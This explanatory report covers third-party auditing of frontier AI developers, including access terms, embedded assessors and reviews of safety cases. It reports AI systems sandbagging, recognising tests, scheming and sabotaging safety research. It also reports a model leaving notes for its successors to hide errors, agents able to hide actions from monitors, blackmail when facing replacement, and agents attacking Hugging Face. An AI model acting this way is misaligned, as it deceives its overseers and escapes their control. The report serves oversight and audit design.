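At **AAL-3**, the auditor works with Tarn for several years. It can inspect every model, and it receives an alert whenever somebody starts a large computing job or switches off the monitor. It also checks how Tarn has used its hardware. Suppose the hardware can perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year and the auditor can account for 97% of them. The other 3% is 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the computation needed to train a frontier model as Illinois defines one. The auditor can therefore conclude that Tarn did not secretly train such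 a model from scratch on this hardware.

Hardware accounts are much weaker evidence about smaller actions. The missing 3% would be enough to run an existing model or train it a little further. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. Disabling a safety feature or carrying weights out on a USB stick takes almost no computing power but can have serious consequences. The AAL-3 auditor relies on its alerts to detect such actions, and someone may have tampered with the alerts.

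At **AAL-4**, several teams that Tarn did not choose would check one another's work. Tarn's chips would produce signed records of what they ran, and inspectors would arrive with little warning and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees who reported hidden hardware could claim a reward. The auditors could then conclude that no unmonitored use took place without relying on the honesty of Tarn's managers, although a completely new method of cheating might still succeed.

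### Objections to the levels

Four numbered levels may look more precise than the methods are. Brundage and colleagues define the levels by time, access and methods, and give no error rate for any of them. More access also helps little if the tests are poor. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two models. They found that technical details readers never see could produce the conclusions, and none of their results passed all the checks needed to count as confirmed. The study is small, but an AAL-2 auditor who repeats a developer's benchmark could easily repeat its hidden mistakes.

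The AAL-2 auditor is also supposed to look for sandbagging, but nobody has a dependable way to do this. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models answered somewhat more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees. The effect was small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. Widening the scope adds further uncertainty. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces many more sources of variation.

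Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone measures this, the order of the levels is easier to defend than the numbers. An auditor who has compared two independent lists of machines knows more than one who accepted the company's list, but no one can say how much less often the first auditor will be wrong.

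A single level can also hide uneven work. Tarn's auditor might check the monitoring at AAL-2 but accept Tarn's word about its training data. Two other grading schemes address this by making the lowest rating the overall grade. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates each stage of a system's life, and its bottom rating means that the assessor didn't get enough access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) scores who controls the auditor, whether an AI used as an auditor shares its underlying model with the system it checks, and how good the evidence is. Using the lowest rating prevents a company from advertising its best score, but it would also hide the good work on Tarn's monitoring. Stating a level for each claim would be more informative.

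The broad scope that Brundage and colleagues favor may also be more than any auditor can handle. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that no one on it understands. Few organizations could assemble such a team, and those that could would probably have to hire from the developers.

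Brundage and colleagues answer that subcontractors or a consortium can supply the missing skills, and that one audit may cover only part of a company as long as other audits cover the rest. This addresses the shortage of skills better than it addresses how to combine the results. One subcontractor might report that Tarn's most dangerous model is safe enough because monitoring is strong, while another reports that the model's weights are poorly protected. Each finding might look manageable alone, but together they mean that someone could steal the weights and run the model without monitoring. The lead auditor has to notice this, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a standard method for combining such findings still needs research.

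## Giving auditors access to systems, records and staff

Tarn could pay for an AAL-2 audit and still not get one if its auditor can't see the evidence. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator sends tasks to a model through a connection the developer opens. The evaluator can see how the model responds, but not how the developer trained it or what the developer's own staff do with it.

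### Nine kinds of access

The table ranges from the access any customer has to the access colleagues have to one another. The claims in it are ones Tarn might make.

| Access | A claim the auditor could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent | Tarn's staff may use a version that doesn't refuse |
| Unreleased model, with safeguards on and off | The new model can't break into a company network | The model may recognise the test and hold back |
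| Weights and activations | The model isn't hiding an ability or a goal | The methods for finding one may miss it |
| Training checkpoints | Deceptive behavior didn't appear partway through training | Tarn may have saved too few checkpoints |
| Code | The monitor reads every command an agent runs | Tarn may be running different code |
| Training data | Tarn didn't train the model on the test questions | Tarn may have left some data out |
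| Incident and activity logs | No agent tried to evade monitoring from March to June | An agent may have worked where nothing kept a log |
| Internal messages | Nobody objected to the release | Somebody may have objected in person |
| Staff interviews | Engineers never skip the risk review | Engineers may be afraid to admit it |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it handles a particular request. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training.

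Access to more confidential material isn't always more useful. To check whether monitoring covers all internal use, an auditor needs code, logs and interviews, and could probably do without the model's weights. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in the model would need the weights much more. Tarn and its auditor should therefore write down what access the auditor needs to check each claim.

Even at the lower end of the table, small differences in access affect what evaluators can learn. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that a copy of the model without safeguards lets evaluators measure the most it can do. Comparing that copy with the normal version shows how much the safeguards achieve. If evaluators can also see the probability the model gives each possible next word, they need fewer repeated runs for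 a precise result. They also need to know which version they are testing, because a developer could submit a cautious version for the test and sell a more helpful one.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Some harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, happens before outsiders have a finished model to test. Outside checks have usually come after training and shortly before release. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* describes this as too late to catch misbehavior in training or to monitor risky internal use.

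Training can also produce behavior that a later test doesn't reveal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who only questions the finished model will not see these notes. Someone with the training records can search for them, find out when they began and check whether training rewarded them.

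Other weaknesses are in the software around the model, where tests of the model alone can't find them. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with all of the user's permissions.

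Tests are also too small to catch rare events. Suppose one of Tarn's agents tries to evade the monitor once in every 10,000 sessions. An evaluator who runs 500 test sessions has about a 5% chance of seeing even one attempt. Tarn's own staff run 400,000 sessions, so their logs should contain about 40 attempts, though the auditor still has to find them. The agents in those sessions also have less reason to suspect a test, and research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them.

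### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). He committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Giving auditors the same access as employees is a vague standard, because a company's cleaners and its head of research are both employees but have very different access. Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful standard, which is that evaluators should see as much as the employees who do similar risk assessments, or as much as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models follow human intentions. If an evaluator asks for more, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason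 for refusing. Regulators already place inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Embedded work had begun on a small scale before the pledges, when METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood into its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too many records to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators with access to the logs therefore also need enough time, and probably better tools, to analyze them.

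The monitoring review that summer had stricter physical security rules. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI later said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, and doing so would have required another visit.

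### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which it calls embedded assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Team and extent | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, training results, checkpoints, monitoring systems, approved staff | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
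| METR | Look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | One training run in the first phase | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks, according to Transluce's announcement of the pilot | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all three in advance |
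| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms improve on the summer's. If all six Apollo researchers work full-time, they will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo can see the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received in training, so it can check whether OpenAI accidentally rewarded deceptive behavior. METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, but only within the chosen run, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts). OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR review of its monitoring, according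 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo's access also has substantial limits. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad, but Apollo may have trouble checking this because it can't read what OpenAI withholds. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

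Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She said none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

The case for open interviews is strong even if OpenAI chooses its contacts in good faith. Suppose 40 engineers at a developer called Tarn run AI agents, and three of them know about a machine without monitoring. If Tarn picked eight of these engineers at random as contacts, there would be about a 50% chance of missing all three. Tarn would probably pick managers and experienced spokespeople instead, who may be even less likely to know about the machine.

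OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

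OpenAI is right that there's no settled standard, but it did have proposals to work from. Charnock and colleagues had published detailed terms in September, and the AI Evaluator Forum had outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. Ahmad's argument is stronger, because Apollo doesn't need every Slack message to find out whether a particular training run rewarded deception, and a small, well-defined project is a sensible way to begin. But Apollo won't find many problems this way that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly contrasts employee-level access with being "hired to do a specific job".

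Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praises the assessors chosen and their planned work but concludes that the program does not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier promise. He is right that the program falls short. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, assessors should be able to see almost anything relevant unless the company has a reason to refuse, but Apollo and Transluce start with an approved list and have to ask for additions.

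### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has promised more access than OpenAI's agreements provide, but it announced its first partnership before settling many of the details. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, promises evaluators "access comparable to an employee's". Under the plan, they will watch models develop in training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. Accenture's staff will also red-team the models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

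The same announcement acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic also promised to name other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. Some critics mocked the idea that a consulting firm was qualified for the work, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*.

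OpenAI has drawn more criticism than Anthropic partly because its assessors published specific restrictions that people could object to. Anthropic's promise is broader, but it will be more useful only if its contracts give evaluators the right to enter a meeting or open a file even when someone at the company objects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 8, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

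Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

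OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the breach of trust went beyond what the three described in their letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization.

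OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and declined to argue the case further, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month, but its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

Whoever is right, the dispute makes interviews at OpenAI harder to interpret. An employee may reasonably fear that a helpful answer to an assessor will later be treated as a leak. If ten engineers say they know of no unmonitored machine, the auditor can't tell whether none exists or whether they are afraid to mention it. But a company also has to be able to dismiss someone who does leak its secrets.

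Before the first interview, Tarn could tell all its staff in writing that they may answer any question within the scope of the audit, except on a few listed subjects that need permission first, such as passwords or customers' personal data. The auditor should choose people from a full staff list and meet them without a manager or escort present. It should interview some people who have nothing unusual to report, so that an invitation doesn't mark someone as a suspect. Where possible, it should then use the records to confirm what it hears, so that a finding doesn't depend on one identifiable employee. If Tarn dismisses or disciplines someone who has spoken to the auditor, it should promptly tell the auditor and allow another interview with that person.

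### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce and easy to misuse once stolen. A competitor could save months of work by learning a new training method. An auditor who works for several developers might also pass an idea from one to another without meaning to.

A secure room guards against the most obvious danger, that somebody copies a file. Tarn would keep the material on its own computers in the room, ban phones and the connection of storage devices, and check any notes before they leave the room. This protects Tarn better than sending the files to the auditor's office, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues favor on-site work. They also suggest vetting evaluators before they start and keeping them away from unrelated operations. But the checks on notes should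 cover only secrets, or Tarn could use them to remove evidence it disliked.

The auditor can also split its team so that fewer people learn a secret. Two people might read the code for Tarn's new training method and pass only their conclusions to the colleagues who write the report. Those colleagues have to trust the two readers' conclusions, but a third person at the auditor, with no ties to Tarn's competitors, could check a sample of the readers' work.

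Non-disclosure terms should define what is secret and for how long. If a developer's agreement covered everything the auditor learned on the premises, the auditor couldn't reveal that the developer had refused it access to the logs. The agreement should allow the auditor to say what it asked for and did not get, to answer a regulator or court, and to warn of immediate danger. A short cooling-off period can stop individual auditors from moving straight to a competitor.

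All this takes staff time at both the auditor and the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and appointing someone at the company to arrange access. In Tarn's four-month audit, an engineer who knows where the logs are and has time to help might save weeks.

### Protecting the auditor's tests

Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. If Tarn learns the questions in a test of hacking ability, they may end up in the training data for its next model. That model could then do well because it has seen the answers, or Tarn could train it to fail those questions and appear safer than it is. Some questions are also dangerous to reveal, for example if they contain details of how to attack a power station. ARC-AGI's creators reportedly let OpenAI's o3 model take only a "semi-private" version of their test because they feared that the fully private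 questions would leak.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let D be the information the developer wants to hide and A the information the auditor needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (D ∩ A ≠ ∅). Let T be the information the auditor wants to hide and L the information the developer needs about the auditor's work. The problem is mutual if T and L also overlap.

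In Tarn's case, the model without safeguards is in both D and A. Tarn doesn't want to hand it over, but the auditor needs it to measure the model's full hacking ability. Tarn also wants to log everything outsiders do with that model, in case someone tries to steal it or use it for a real attack. But the log would contain the auditor's questions, so those questions are in both T and L.

Embedded work makes this second problem worse. An assessor who uses the developer's laptop and network could, in principle, reveal every test to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

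Technical methods can help with both problems. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read. Tarn would load its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor would load its encrypted questions. The enclave would run an agreed program, release only the score and delete the rest. A signed record from the chip would show both sides which program ran. AVERI's pilot with Google used a sealed environment for the same purpose.

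A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether Tarn switched models, because changing even one number in the file changes the code. Tarn could give the auditor the hash of the weights it tested, and the auditor could later check that the released model has the same hash. The auditor would still have to calculate the released model's hash on the machines that serve customers, or use some other trusted way to confirm what runs there. With a zero-knowledge proof, Tarn could also prove that it performed a particular calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a large model, though, producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself.

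These methods work best for fixed tests that produce a simple result. An auditor looking for unexpected behavior needs to read the model's answers, change the questions and try again, and each answer may reveal something about the model. Both sides also need to trust the enclave's manufacturer and review the program that runs inside it. Cryptography also can't protect an engineer who wants to tell the auditor about a missing log. Tarn should therefore use a sealed environment for the auditor's private tests, and a secure room with ordinary legal protections for records and code.

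### An access checklist

The auditor also needs to keep good records of its own test environment. In *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary published by SC Media, the author asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell which clients' tests it had affected. The question is a practical one, because in 2026 a test environment run by the security company Irregular was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and a model under test attacked a real website. Before signing, Tarn and its auditor should agree in writing on the following:

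1. For each claim in the audit, which models, code, data, logs and people the auditor will need.
2. A full list of Tarn's models and their versions, with a way to confirm that the auditor is testing the right one.
3. Access to anything else relevant on request, within a fixed number of days, unless Tarn gives a specific reason in writing. Someone outside the team under audit should hear appeals.
4. A search of internal messages on named subjects and dates. If Tarn won't allow the auditor to search them itself, the auditor should choose the search terms and watch Tarn run them.
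5. A staff list from which the auditor picks its interviewees, private meetings, and a ban on punishing anyone for an honest answer within the agreed rules.
6. Some visits and log requests without notice, so that Tarn can't prepare for them as PIP did.
7. Enough computing power and time to search the logs, and a person at Tarn who can explain them.
8. Rules for devices, notes and secret material that protect Tarn without letting it read the auditor's private tests.
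9. Limits on what the auditor's own tests may reach, a way to stop them quickly, and a record of each test's setup that both sides keep.
10. A right to return after a serious incident, after a major change to the system, and to check whether Tarn has fixed the problems the auditor found.
11. A log of every request, refusal and delay, which the auditor may use in its report.

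## Reviewing the developer's safety evidence

Once the access terms are in place, Tarn's auditor will have test results, logs and written arguments, nearly all of them produced by Tarn. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods. An auditor needs both, but the confirmatory assessment should come first because it shows what the developer's tests left open, which the auditor should know before designing new ones.

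Both jobs are easier if the auditor checks specific claims instead of forming a general impression of the company. Apollo Research proposed this approach for embedded evaluators in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, and wants the results made public. In a post the next day on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, Apollo said that every safety case on scheming must make four claims and that evaluators need deep, lasting access to verify them. A company that commits to specific claims can't just say that the overall risk is low, and if a claim fails, readers can see which one.

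### Checking one claim

Suppose Tarn's safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) includes the sentence "Our coding agent is unlikely to sabotage our safety research." As evidence, Tarn offers 300 simulated research tasks in which the agent sabotaged nothing.

The auditor should first ask Tarn to rewrite the claim so that it could be proved false, because "unlikely" fits almost any finding. A better version would be: "From March to June, version 4.2 of the agent deliberately spoiled a safety experiment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions." Reviewers have found similar vagueness in Anthropic's wording. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers asked how complex and suggested that Anthropic could define this by task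 length. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers also objected that Anthropic never said how much misbehavior, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.

Next, the auditor lists what must be true for the evidence to support the claim. *Declare and Justify* (2024) makes the case that developers should state and justify such assumptions themselves. The auditor should still write its own list, because people rarely mention an assumption they have never thought to doubt. METR uses an "assurance checklist" for this. It sent one to Anthropic early in the 2025 review, asking the company to confirm facts on which METR's assessment would depend. Tarn's claim rests on at least five assumptions:

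| Assumption | Tarn's evidence | The auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't treat the tasks as tests | Its written reasoning rarely mentions tests | Compare its behavior in the tests with its logged behavior at work |
| The tasks gave it a real chance to sabotage something | Descriptions of the tasks | Have a specialist attempt the sabotage by hand in ten of them |
| The grader would notice sabotage | An accuracy figure from the safety team | Plant sabotage in copies of some transcripts and count how much the grader finds |
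| Tarn reported every run | A table of results | Compare the table with computing records |
| Staff use the version that Tarn tested | A version number | Compare the hashes of the two sets of weights |

The auditor then traces each piece of evidence back to the original record. The grader's accuracy figure might come from a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet from 40 transcripts that two employees labelled in an afternoon. This kind of tracing led METR to downgrade one of its doubts about the Opus 4.6 report from significant to minor. The doubt was about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks and disclosed that the scan had failed for 4% of them, and that its staff had given those a basic check instead.

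It also helps to rank the evidence by how easily it could be wrong without anybody noticing and by how much the conclusion depends on it. Results the auditor produced itself are usually the strongest, followed by records kept outside the team under review, the team's own records, interview answers and, last, a signed statement. But strong evidence can be irrelevant to the conclusion. Anthropic cited Opus 4's weakness to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text hijack a model, as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence. An auditor could have spent a week verifying the weakness without learning anything about whether the model could carry out such plans. METR asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if it turned out to be wrong.

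The auditor should re-perform the work behind the critical evidence. Tarn's auditor might rerun 30 of the 300 tasks and regrade 50 transcripts without seeing the original grades. It must choose the sample itself. If Tarn's grader had missed sabotage in six of the 300 runs, regrading 50 at random would give the auditor about a 67% chance of including at least one of those six, and regrading 150 would raise the chance to more than 98%.

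Somebody on the team should also look for evidence against the claim. They can start by writing the strongest argument that Tarn's agent does sabotage research, then ask what traces this would leave, such as experiments that failed for no clear reason. The company's employees may already have made this argument. METR read an unredacted draft critique that Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team had written of the 2025 report, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

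Finally, the auditor writes down what it did not verify, beside the conclusion. For example, it might write, "We reran 30 tests and regraded 50. We relied on Tarn's statement that it used no other version of the agent, and we did not examine sessions before March."

### What 300 clean runs can show

Even if every assumption in the table holds, Tarn's 300 tests don't support its claim. If the agent sabotages its work with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the sabotage rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same upper limit.

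Tarn claimed a rate below 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower. At exactly that rate, 300 runs would have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of revealing a failure. Tarn would need roughly 30,000 clean runs to support the claim with 95% confidence.

The runs may not be independent either. Suppose Tarn wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times. If the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on the scenario, Tarn has in effect ten observations, and the same calculation shows only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The auditor should first ask how many different situations the tests covered, and then how many runs there were.

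### When a result misleads

The calculation also assumes that the tests measured the right thing. One common reason they don't is weak elicitation, where the testers haven't tried hard enough to bring out what a model can do. An agent that completes a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks by voting among, for instance, 1,000 generated answers, although it didn't think this would make sabotage much more likely. METR's more serious objection, to the Opus 4.6 report, was that Anthropic had only limited evidence on how well the model could hide its activities and had not used strong methods, such as additional training, to find out. A low score can also mean that the model refused the task, so an auditor should ask for separate counts of refusals and failures.

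A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, and its written reasoning doesn't always show this. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's internal workings, so they can alter its activations and see whether its behavior changes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They examined both the models' tendency to sabotage safety research and their ability to tell a test from real use. Interpreting the sabotage results requires knowing whether the models could tell they were being tested. If Tarn's agent recognised 270 of its 300 tests, only the other 30 provide much evidence of how it behaves at work, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to about 10%.

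Selective reporting can make a poor result look good without anyone lying. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1%. A batch of 100 runs will be clean, with no failures, about 37% of the time. If Tarn's engineers run five batches, adjusting the instructions a little each time, they have a 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch. They may sincerely believe that the other batches had a faulty setup. The auditor can find the unreported batches in the computing records. It can also ask Tarn to set the pass mark and send it to the auditor before running any test.

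A developer may change a model after an auditor tests it. Apollo Research recommended against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and later, with Anthropic's permission, compared it with the version Anthropic released. When Apollo gave the models no particular goal or encouragement to pursue one, the released version schemed half as often as the early one. When Apollo pushed them strongly towards a goal, it found no significant difference. Apollo is still unsure whether its recommendation was right or too cautious. An auditor who applied the early results to the released model would have overestimated how often it schemed in the first setting and been roughly right about the second, but couldn't have known this without a second test.

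Comparisons between models also need care. In a July 9, 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, included in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence of substantially higher scheming risk than in the comparison models. That same week, agents running Sol made up about 5% of those that attacked Hugging Face. Apollo's finding may still have been correct, because a model can be no worse than its predecessors and still be capable of serious misconduct, particularly alongside hundreds of other agents.

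Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a dispute that included Anthropic's experiments on whether models facing replacement would resort to blackmail. One of the researchers denied having told the model to blackmail anyone, since it could always have accepted being replaced. Another, Evan Hubinger, said Anthropic had been very open that this was stress-testing and not normal use. Both points are fair, but they don't establish how often a model would resort to blackmail in normal use, which an auditor has to find out from the logs.

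### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 covered nine ways the model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. METR saw the unredacted report, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for autonomy. It also interviewed key employees.

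METR then rated each claim separately on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might follow bad aims by something like instinct, without stating them in its written reasoning. The process improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final one listed nine minor and three significant issues. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist, so readers can't judge how firmly the company confirmed the assumptions behind the conclusion.

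The 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 rested on four general claims about "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained with its current methods are fairly unlikely to have such goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
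| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim, which got the best rating, is only that the tests found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on the third claim, about which METR was uncertain. A company could collect many favorable ratings by making similarly modest claims, so an auditor should also explain how the claims depend on one another.

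METR was uncertain partly because Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't do long, complex work alone was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't think would reliably reveal a dangerous new ability. Anthropic also told METR in private that one set of experiments, on whether the model could secretly complete a side task, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill at this. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried about errors elsewhere in the report.

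METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider this evidence, but an auditor who has to sign before a release won't have it.

Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. Without such a record, a reader might apply METR's opinion to a version it had not seen.

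In a later review, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). According to METR (2026), the updated review also took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public version. This doesn't mean the risk was high, since a conclusion may be true even if the evidence for it is poor. An auditor should be able to reject an argument without having to prove the opposite. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026.

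### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI set much narrower limits when it asked METR and others to review its safety work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish, which would let anyone download and retrain it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it reached "High", the company's threshold for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. To find out, its researchers trained versions of the model on relevant material, gave them tools such as a web browser, and combined several answers to get better results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that these versions scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, across the company's internal tests. Because o3 itself was below High, OpenAI concluded that the retrained versions were too.

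In its account of external testing, OpenAI calls this kind of outside check a "methodology review". The reviewers judged the company's experiments rather than running their own. They received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini, and then met the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days.

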